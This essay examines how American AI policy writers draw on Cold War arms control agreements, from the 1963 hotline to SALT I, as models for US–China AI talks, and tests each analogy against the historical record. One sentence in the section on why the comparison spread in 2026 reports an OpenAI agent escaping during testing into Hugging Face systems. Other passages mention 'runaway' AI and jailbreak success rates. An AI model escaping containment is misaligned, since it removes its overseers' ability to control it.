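# How AI strategy writing uses Cold War arms control as a model for US–China policy

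## The agreements, the AI talks and how to test a comparison

Between 1963 and 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed several agreements on nuclear weapons, though both kept building more for most of that time. Since 2023 a number of American writers on artificial intelligence, including former officials, think-tank researchers and AI strategists, have used that history as a model for US policy towards China. They argue, roughly, that the United States and China are rivals in AI as the superpowers were in missiles, and that some of the dangers threaten both countries, whoever is ahead. They conclude that the United States could compete and negotiate with China at the same time, as it did with the Soviet Union.

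In arms control, hedging means building up one's own capability while negotiating limits, so that one is protected whether or not the talks succeed. Almost everyone in the debate favours some hedging, but they disagree about how to balance the buildup against the talks. Their positions depend a good deal on which Cold War episode they pick. Writers who start from the 1963 hotline tend to recommend modest talks, while those who start from the missile deployments of the 1980s may recommend that the United States build a commanding lead before it offers China anything.

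### The Cold War agreements

These are the agreements that AI writers cite most often. All but one were deals between Washington and Moscow.

- 20 June 1963, the hotline agreement. Eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments set up a direct teletype link for emergencies.
- 5 August 1963, the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and kept the right to test underground.
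- 26 May 1972, SALT I and the ABM Treaty. SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. A five-year agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers, and a separate treaty restricted defences against such missiles (ABM means anti-ballistic missile).
- 18 June 1979, SALT II. This treaty set equal ceilings on long-range missiles and bombers. The US Senate never voted on it.
- 12 December 1979, the dual-track decision. This was a decision within NATO, the Western alliance: to deploy new US intermediate-range missiles in Europe while offering Moscow talks to limit such missiles.
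- 8 December 1987, the INF Treaty (for intermediate-range nuclear forces). The two sides agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km.
- 31 July 1991, START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. It was the first treaty to cut the long-range arsenals, to 6,000 warheads a side under its counting rules.

"Strategic" in these names refers to the long-range weapons each country could use to strike the other's homeland. In 1962 the United States had several times as many of them as the Soviet Union. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles, while the United States had more bombers and more warheads. Negotiators called this parity, meaning that the two rivals were roughly equal in overall strategic strength. One of the main disagreements among AI writers is whether a rival will accept limits only at parity or can be pushed into accepting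 them while it is behind.

Missile and warhead counts diverged because of the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), which let one missile carry several warheads, each able to hit a different target. The American Minuteman III carried three. Under a freeze on launchers, each side could therefore still multiply its warheads without building new silos. Treaty drafters counted launchers partly because satellites could photograph silos but could not see how many warheads a missile carried. The 1972 agreements provided for no inspectors on the ground. Each government instead checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's.

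Officials on both sides worried about breakout, which meant one side suddenly exceeding agreed limits to gain a decisive advantage before the other could respond. Détente was the easing of US–Soviet tension in the 1970s through arms control, trade and agreed rules of conduct, while the rivalry continued. Linkage meant tying progress on one issue, such as arms control, to the rival's conduct on others.

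### The US–China talks on AI

The record of US–China AI talks is much shorter. The first government-to-government talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led a delegation drawn from five government bodies, including the ministry and the internet regulator, and a Communist Party foreign affairs office. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* takes the department's leading role as a sign that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, whereas the Americans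 wanted a specialist channel on AI risk.

The Geneva talks produced no joint statement or project. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reported that American officials afterwards complained of China's "misuse of AI", while Chinese officials complained of "restrictions and pressure". The restrictions were mainly US export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.

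The only widely quoted result came six months later, when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement is one sentence in a meeting summary, and it does not define human control or give either government a way to check the other's compliance.

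People who follow the talks disagree about how much the Geneva meeting contributed to the nuclear sentence. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats the sentence as the product of the meeting. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the meeting stalled, and want future delegations to pair senior officials with real technical experts. Both could be right, since presidents can agree on a sentence without much technical groundwork. The two governments held no further formal discussion of AI risk for two years. Under President Donald Trump, according to Geopolitechs, their dealings over AI were mostly about chips.

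That changed at the Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026. Four days later, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House made no formal announcement at the time, and its officials said different things in interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump, asked on Fox News about guardrails, said he wanted some but that it was hard to adopt them while competing: "It does not really work that way too much."

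At the summit, Xi also revived a Cold War phrase when he proposed "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear theory, strategic stability is a balance in which neither side would gain by striking first, but Xi's phrase covers the whole relationship. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reads it as an attempt to extend the trade truce and gain time. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that Washington wanted the competition to be manageable enough to bring benefits, while Beijing wanted to change the language used to describe the relationship. The Cold War words in these communiqués are therefore weak evidence that either government has a Cold War model in mind.

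Experts in both countries had modest expectations. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whose views appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, called a sweeping framework unrealistic and asked for narrow work, such as exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents. She worried that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposed extending the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia and adding operational detail. The Americans MacCarthy and Schonander wanted a non-negotiated exchange of technical practice, not an arms-control-style deal, and wanted export controls excluded from discussion. Beijing might find that last condition hard to accept, since its officials had complained about export controls in Geneva.

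Before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026). The White House then announced a standing dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that some people had likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it.

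The two official versions differed on what to call AI. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese State Council's text calls it AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed both texts.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the September deal would not restrain either country's AI development or alter the balance between them, and that it includes no enforcement or verification, so she does not consider it arms control. She classifies it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that reduces secrecy and helps rivals communicate, in the hope of preventing accidental escalation. Her classification seems right, and it matters because several of the AI proposals are based on treaties that did limit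 weapons, while the United States and China have so far agreed to nothing of that kind on AI.

Bessent set out a slightly fuller agenda in a New York speech on 10 November, according to a Reuters report in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

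The Chinese account is less detailed. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, has Xi asking for closer coordination on AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). For now, claims of a "Shenzhen agreement" on military AI rest on Bessent's account. Trump opposed global AI rules at the same gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

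The United States was tightening its chip rules during the talks. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters analysis published by AsiaOne, noted that a further US restriction on China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the leaders met. The Commerce Department had also moved against Chinese companies renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Bessent saw no conflict between the talks and the competition. Negotiating while competing is a kind of hedging, though the talks do not yet involve any limits. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami.

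### Why the comparison spread in 2026

Part of the explanation is AI itself. In May, Bessent described a "step function jump" in capability with Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Chinese government, pointed to the same model as evidence that the risks had become global. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) also saw urgency in an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September, prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter regulation for weeks. AI companies were themselves calling for "pacing", the usual word for deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models, by agreement or alone. The Atlantic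 Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda that month because of concern about catastrophic risks to humanity.

New START, the 2010 successor to the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement, three years after Russia had suspended its participation. Writers are therefore recommending arms control for AI just as the nuclear original has lapsed. The expiry could mean that such agreements never last, or that people noticed their value when they ended, but it is not enough on its own to show which.

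### Three questions for every case

The method here comes from two books on how governments use history. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Ernest May, a historian, taught a course at Harvard for officials who would use historical parallels whether or not historians approved. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) recommends that officials first sort their beliefs about the present situation into what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed. Then, before anyone argues about what to do, they should write a list of likenesses and a list of differences for each parallel that comes to mind.

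Neustadt and May discuss the swine flu scare of 1976. A young soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a strain that health officials linked to the pandemic of 1918, and President Gerald Ford's administration set out to vaccinate the whole country. No epidemic came, and the government halted the programme that December after reports of a paralysing illness among vaccinated people. A list of similarities with 1918 would have included the type of virus and the death of a healthy young man, while a list of differences would have included the number of deaths, one against hundreds of thousands, and the arrival of antibiotics in between. Neustadt and May also borrowed a question from Russell Alexander, a public-health professor who advised on the programme: what new evidence would change your mind, and by when would you need it?

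Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) explains why the lists are necessary. Khong, a political scientist, studied the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Using declassified records and interviews, he argued that officials used historical parallels to judge what sort of problem they faced, how much was at stake and which options were likely to succeed, and not just to sell policies they had already chosen. He also drew on psychology to explain why they chose their parallels badly. People tend to pick a past event that is easy to recall and looks similar on the surface, and then hold on to it when contrary evidence turns up.

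His central example was the Korean War. Put as three questions, it shows how the later sections will proceed.

Part of testing a comparison is identifying what its author says happened. For example, officials who favoured intervention said that in 1950 the United States had met communist aggression with force and saved South Korea.

The comparison between Korea and South Vietnam was partly accurate, but it left out several differences. George Ball, the under secretary of state, listed them for his colleagues in October 1964. In Korea, the United States had fought with a United Nations mandate, beside a stable local government, against an army that had openly crossed a border. None of these conditions held in South Vietnam.

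Which policy does the omission favour? Intervention, since each missing fact made success in Vietnam look more likely than it was.

In the AI cases, the policies are racing, which puts the American lead first, and cooperation, which puts agreement with China first. An omission favours racing if including the missing fact would weaken the argument for building faster, and cooperation if including it would weaken the argument for a deal. A single essay can contain both kinds of omission.

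Some similarities and differences apply to every case. In both periods, two countries are well ahead of the rest, distrust each other and have reason to fear an accident or a false alarm. The differences are at least as large. Governments owned the missiles, whereas private companies build the leading American models, and Bessent said in May that their cooperation with the US government had been entirely voluntary. The United States and China also trade far more than the superpowers ever did, and American firms may still sell China one fairly advanced AI chip, Nvidia's H200, under licence. It is also unclear which year of the Cold War the present resembles. Bessent and Trump both say that China is well behind, which would make 1962 a closer match than 1972. If the gap is smaller, the treaties of the 1970s become more relevant.

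The third question needs care because every author leaves things out, especially in a short essay. An omission counts against an argument only if knowing the missing fact would give a reader reason to doubt the recommendation. Even then, the policy may be good for reasons unrelated to the Cold War.

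## Narrow agreements between rivals: Sullivan, Beall and the crisis accords of 1963 to 1972

The least ambitious proposal that draws on the Cold War would let the AI race continue and have the two countries reach agreements about a few dangers that threaten both. Its best-known advocate is Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser when Washington and Beijing agreed on their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, called for sustained talks between senior officials "even as each strives for the lead in the AI race". He worries about terrorists using AI to make a new pathogen or paralyse infrastructure, military systems starting a war by accident, automated trading crashing the markets and, later, a powerful AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend. He thinks the United States can address these dangers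 without giving up its lead, which he tried to protect in office by restricting chip sales.

Sullivan's main evidence is the 2024 sentence. Hardly anyone wants an AI to control nuclear weapons, yet the wording took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and a deal with Washington would separate China from Russia. For Sullivan, the result shows that the United States and China can manage a risk together while competing. But the negotiation was slow even though neither government had to give up anything it wanted, so an agreement that required concessions could take much longer.

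Sullivan thinks the nuclear comparison has "some merit" but lists five ways in which AI is different:

- A rival can detect and count missiles and warheads. Nobody can count algorithms in the same way, or be sure of everything that one of them can do.
- The line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear, and an international agency polices it. The same AI model can advance scientific research and help to kill people.
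- Arms control dealt mainly with threats from one state to another. AI also brings threats from terrorists and from the systems themselves.
- Competing private companies build American AI, so diplomats cannot settle matters without them.
- Experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will go, whereas with nuclear weapons "you basically knew what you were dealing with".

Some of these contrasts are less sharp than they look, because nuclear officials had versions of the same problems.

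Sullivan went further a month later in the PBS interview *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026). He predicted talks "as serious, as technical, as sustained as we did in the Cold War", with higher stakes and a harder problem to solve. He doubted that a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, would suit a technology with so many uses, and he wanted a new institution that included companies and civil society.

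Sullivan named no particular Cold War agreement in the essay or the interview. His request for direct government talks, however modest at first, fits the hotline, but talks as long and technical as those between the superpowers would look more like SALT, which limited weapons.

### A floor under the competition

Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, wrote a more combative version in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a Townhall column published while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing in May 2026. Beall, who now runs the AI Policy Network, wants a "competition floor". Above it, the United States "accelerates as hard as it can", tightens export controls and fights for market share. Below it, the two governments coordinate on only two dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and "runaway" AI that escapes human control. Beall asked the presidents for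 one sentence acknowledging the shared risk, and for one official on each side with authority to work out the rest. He wrote that the arrangement should hold however the rest of the relationship goes.

Despite their different tones, Sullivan and Beall would both keep the chip restrictions and expect agreement to start small and grow. They disagree about the 2024 Geneva meeting, which Sullivan calls an important step and Beall says "produced nothing because there was no leverage". Washington already had chip controls in place, and the Chinese delegation complained about them, so a lack of leverage probably does not fully explain the result.

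Knight and Singer's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) goes into more detail about what rivals could share. It cites a Cold War precedent in which American scientists gave the Soviet Union information about technology for preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the same episode and names the technology as permissive action links, coded locks that keep a weapon from working without authorisation.

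Knight and Singer propose that the two countries share their methods of looking for dangers but not their findings. The countries could compare ways of organising red teams, which attack a model's safety controls to expose weaknesses, and discuss how to run laboratory studies that measure whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds. They could also discuss content filters and other safeguards that sit outside the model, but not anything that requires access to its inner workings. To show why Americans should care, Knight and Singer cite US government tests in which standard techniques for bypassing safeguards worked 94 percent of the time on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and 8 percent of the time on comparable American models.

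RAND cautions that help with safety must not also advance China's AI. This may be harder than it was with locks, because a lock does not improve the bomb, while a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Knight and Singer's limit on sharing inner workings deals with part of the problem but leaves out some of the most useful safety research.

Other writers focus on maritime safety. In the Center for a New American Security's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler ask what happens when one country's autonomous ship collides with another's. They want talks that prevent such accidents without "unrealistic constraints" on military innovation. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as their model. Under that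 agreement, American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren conclude that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit from attending.

### Test-ban talks before the Cuban crisis

Chris McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department and on AI at Biden's National Security Council, doubts that Beijing will accept much until something changes its calculations. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that US–Russian nuclear negotiations "produced zero substantive results until the Cuban Missile Crisis", and that China has never been through anything comparable. He would therefore widen the American lead first and bargain later. The superpowers had signed at least one agreement before October 1962, though very few, and some of their unsigned work turned out to matter.

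The talks grew out of public fear of fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear devices in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). The most notorious was the American "Bravo" test of 1954. Its designers expected a yield of eight megatons and got about 15, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat (Atomic Archive, *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*). Sullivan's remark that one basically knew what one was dealing with makes the 1950s sound more predictable than they were.

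In March 1958 Moscow announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. That summer, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect tests in the air down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to halt American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries rushed through a last round of tests and then stopped. The moratorium lasted almost three years, without a treaty or international inspectors.

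The formal negotiations went worse. In January 1959 the Americans announced new seismic data suggesting that underground tests would be much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. The data were misleading because an Air Force office had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but the work was so secret that the mistake took years to find. Moscow also obstructed the talks, for a time insisting on a veto over inspections. But one of the main obstacles was a classified American error, and governments that keep their AI evaluations secret could easily make a similar one.

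By the spring of 1960, the negotiators had nonetheless agreed on the outline of a ban, with a separate moratorium for small underground tests. They left the number of inspections each country would accept and the length of the moratorium to a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of an agreement. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. President John F. Kennedy resumed American tests within weeks, and the two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

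Twelve governments, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, did sign one agreement in these years, *The Antarctic Treaty*, on 1 December 1959. It banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and allowed inspections anywhere, at any time. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, calls it the first arms control agreement after the Second World War. It was not bilateral, but neither was the 1963 test ban, which McGuire counts and which Britain also signed. McGuire could more reasonably object that the signatories gave up very little. Musto (2019) explains in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* that the Eisenhower administration liked the treaty partly because it seemed unlikely to affect wider disarmament talks.

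The hotline was also an older idea. *Hot Line Agreements*, from the Federation of American Scientists, dates an American proposal for rapid communication between heads of government to April 1962 and a similar Soviet one to July, three months before the crisis. The Soviet proposal was part of a plan for general disarmament, and Moscow would not separate it from the rest. In December, after the crisis, the United States suggested that the two governments could take up such measures individually. The crisis seems to have persuaded both governments to accept a hotline without waiting for a broader agreement.

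It probably also helped change Khrushchev's mind on testing. In 1959, 1961 and 1962 the Americans had proposed a ban that left out underground tests, but he rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. Secret messages and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June then broke the deadlock. The final treaty took ten days to negotiate, which the State Department history reproduced by Atomic Archive attributes to the years of discussion beforehand.

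So McGuire has good grounds for thinking that a scare made the leaders act, but not for dismissing the four years before it. Leaving those years out strengthens the case for racing, because if early talks achieve nothing, Washington loses little by postponing them while it builds a lead. But if early talks are the reason a treaty can be ready in ten days once leaders want one, postponing them would make a quick agreement harder to reach. McGuire does allow that a dialogue could lay a foundation for later negotiations, which puts him closer to Sullivan than his summary of the history suggests.

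### What the two governments promised in 1963

The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), which set up the hotline, required little of each government beyond keeping its end of the line working at all times and delivering messages promptly to its head of government. The annex specified a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a back-up radio circuit through Tangier. Each side gave the other four sets of teletype equipment, so that Moscow could write in Russian and Washington in English. The United States also sold the Soviet Union encoding machines, and each government made the coding tapes for the messages it sent. This small transfer of technology between enemies was roughly the kind that Knight and Singer recommend, and neither side had to reveal how it protected its other secrets.

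The hotline memorandum did not define an emergency. The Americans had argued in December 1962 that it was neither necessary nor desirable to specify every use in advance. In September 2026, commentators pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the new US–China channel on AI. The hotline had the same gap for its first eight years. Washington still used it, for instance during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, to keep Moscow from misreading American fleet movements in the Mediterranean.

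The more serious doubt is whether Beijing would answer a hotline call. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days and suspended military contacts. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to respond. Soviet leaders treated hotline messages as urgent, and American officials may wrongly assume that Chinese leaders will do the same.

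The Limited Test Ban Treaty required more of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. They gave up all but underground tests and promised that no underground explosion would spread radioactive debris beyond their own borders. By leaving out underground tests, they avoided the dispute over on-site inspections that had blocked a complete ban.

The treaty covered "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapons tests. George Ball, who would critique the Korean comparison a year later, explained that the parties could not reliably tell a peaceful explosion from a military one without further controls, so they banned both. Nuclear diplomats therefore also had a dual-use problem, but they could ban both kinds of explosion because hardly anyone depended on the peaceful ones. A similar ban on AI would mean giving up its uses in medicine and software along with the weapons, so Sullivan's second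 contrast still holds, though for a slightly different reason from his.

His third contrast, between threats from states and threats from others, is weaker. One of Kennedy's main reasons for wanting a test ban was to keep more countries, above all China, from getting nuclear weapons. He told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev did not respond. The idea that the two leading powers should unite against an outside danger is therefore old, and it did not work very well in 1963. China refused to sign the treaty, exploded its first device in October 1964 and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980. Knight and Singer fear an individual with a model and a pathogen, and an understanding between Washington and Beijing would not bind that person, just as the treaty did not bind China.

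The Moscow negotiations do support one piece of Beall's advice. The Soviet government wanted to link the test ban to a non-aggression pact between East and West. Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, paid the idea lip service and kept the talks on the test ban. American officials who expect China to bring export controls into every conversation about AI could reasonably try the same.

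### Accidents and ships, 1971 and 1972

On 30 September 1971, the superpowers filled the gap the hotline had left. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) required each side to tell the other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to try to make the weapon harmless. Each also had to report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of war, and to give notice of missile launches that would travel beyond its territory towards the other. Urgent messages would go by the hotline.

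Some AI writers now propose similar duties. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026) proposes prompt notification when an autonomous system malfunctions, when non-state actors steal a leading model, or when a compromised AI system attacks critical infrastructure. But in 1971 the accident would have involved a government's own warhead, and that government would probably have known about it first. An AI company might discover a theft or an escape days before any official did, so a notification duty between governments would be of limited use without a matching duty on companies. Sullivan's point about private developers therefore matters more for notification than for a simple hotline.

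On safeguards, the 1971 agreement was much looser. Each side agreed to maintain and improve its own precautions against accidental or unauthorised use "as it deems necessary". The agreement did not require the sharing of safeguards that Knight and Singer and RAND cite.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement addressed a simpler problem. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships were bumping one another and their aircraft were making mock attacks. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Washington proposed talks in March 1968, Moscow accepted in November 1970, and the two navies' staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions, well away from political attention. John Warner, the American navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov of the Soviet navy signed it during the Moscow summit of May 1972.

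The agreement required captains and pilots to stay out of the other side's formations, use recognised signals, keep surveillance ships at a safe distance, and stop simulating attacks or shining lights on each other's bridges. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the parties chose general rules of conduct over fixed distances. They extended the agreement to non-military ships in 1973. They reported incidents through naval attachés and met every year to review complaints.

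Those annual meetings are the best evidence for Beall's idea of a floor that holds in bad times. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the naval historian Winkler (2022) describes the May 1980 review, held a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations against one vessel, the USS *Harlan County*, in April alone. The chief of naval operations considered postponing the review. A legal adviser objected that the review was the place to complain about violations, and that Moscow might treat a postponement as a breach. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment. The Soviet officers repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

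The system changed behaviour on both sides. In 1983 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said that Soviet crews had stopped practices that Washington had raised at the reviews, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers. Two years later he said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

China's record is less encouraging. Regular meetings can keep a dialogue going without making pilots more careful. The 1998 maritime agreement that Godek and Elmgren use as a model was in force when the two aircraft collided in 2001, and still in force in October 2023, when a Chinese fighter made a series of dangerous manoeuvres around an American B-52 at night over the South China Sea. *The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) opens with the 2023 encounter.

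Beall claims that the superpowers "took more than a decade to build toward nuclear coordination" after the Cuban crisis, and his Chinese counterpart replied sourly about the fate of the Soviet Union. But several agreements came within a decade. The hotline took eight months, the test ban nine months, the accidents agreement just under nine years, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement about nine and a half. Beall may have meant the whole structure of nuclear diplomacy, which did take longer, but the shorter intervals would have supported his proposal better. He was asking two presidents for one sentence and two officials, and the hotline is a good example of rivals moving quickly.

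Beall also leaves out the link between these agreements and the talks on limiting weapons, an omission that favours racing. The 1971 accidents agreement came from a working group under the SALT delegations, and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was one of several that the leaders' summit produced, along with SALT I. The Incidents at Sea Agreement might have come anyway, since both navies had practical reasons to want rules at sea whatever happened to the missile talks. The accidents agreement is more closely connected, because the people who negotiated it were already discussing limits on weapons. Beall wants cooperation below the floor with no limits above it, but by 1971 the superpowers were no longer working that way.

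### What the accords left alone

Judged by their own aims, the narrow agreements did good. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A 2001 American government study, cited by Burr and Montford, tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

The arms race continued under these accords. Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs of Staff over to the test ban by accepting their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. Underground tests became routine and, in Burr and Montford's judgment, helped both countries develop new weapons. The Federation of American Scientists likewise notes that the Incidents at Sea Agreement did not directly affect the size, weaponry or force structure of either navy. Between the 1963 hotline agreement and the 1972 summit, the Soviet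 Union went from far behind in long-range missiles to rough parity. This matters for hawks who like Beall's floor, because the accords did nothing to protect the American lead.

The 1963 treaty moved nuclear tests underground, and the other three accords did not restrict the weapons programmes. This does not undermine the case made by Sullivan, Beall, or Knight and Singer, who openly aim to make the competition safer. It is a problem for anyone who cites the same agreements in support of pacing.

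The closest Cold War precedent for a pause in AI training is the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, which Sullivan, Beall, McGuire, and Knight and Singer all leave out. It shows that rivals can stop a dangerous activity for almost three years on little more than parallel promises, without a crisis forcing them to. But it began with a rush of last-minute tests and ended when one side resumed testing during an unrelated dispute. The American weapons laboratories and the Pentagon had pressed throughout for permission to start again. A pause in training the most capable AI models could go the same way, with companies hurrying to finish large training runs before it began and preparing the next ones while it lasted.

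## A negotiated limit: Kissinger and Allison's AI arms control and SALT I

The accords of 1963 to 1972 left both arsenals free to grow. Anyone who wants the United States and China to limit AI itself needs a case in which rivals agreed to limit their weapons. The obvious one is SALT I, the two agreements that President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972. Its best-known advocate as a model for AI was Henry Kissinger, who helped negotiate it as Nixon's national security adviser and later became secretary of state. In October 2023, a few weeks before he died at 100, he and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in *Foreign Affairs*.

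Kissinger and Allison argue that the superpowers found "islands of shared interests" even while each sought superiority. Neither wanted more countries to get the bomb, and each worried that a terrorist or rogue officer on the other side might get hold of one. Then the arsenals grew until neither country could attack without the other destroying it in return, which strategists called mutual assured destruction (MAD). Both governments tried to escape this vulnerability and failed. After that, in their account, each learned to limit itself and to persuade the other to do the same, and the treaties followed.

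Kissinger and Allison thought AI was at an early point in a similar history. In their view, only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing power to train the most advanced models, so the two countries had a short time to agree on rules before others caught up. The article asked Biden and Xi to meet privately around that November's Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. Each would explain how he saw the risks, what his government was doing about the catastrophic ones, and how it kept its companies from exporting them. An advisory group of American and Chinese scientists would then prepare the next round through Track II diplomacy, in which governments let respected private citizens talk without formally endorsing them. In the longer run, Kissinger and Allison wanted an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea that Sullivan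 later doubted.

Despite the reference to arms control in its title, the article proposes few limits. Kissinger and Allison do not say what the two countries should cap, how to count it or what Washington would give up in return. Their firmest proposals are domestic. They call for a national commission to draw up mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model. Biden and Xi met in November 2023, and the Geneva talks followed six months later, so the two governments took at least the first step the article suggested.

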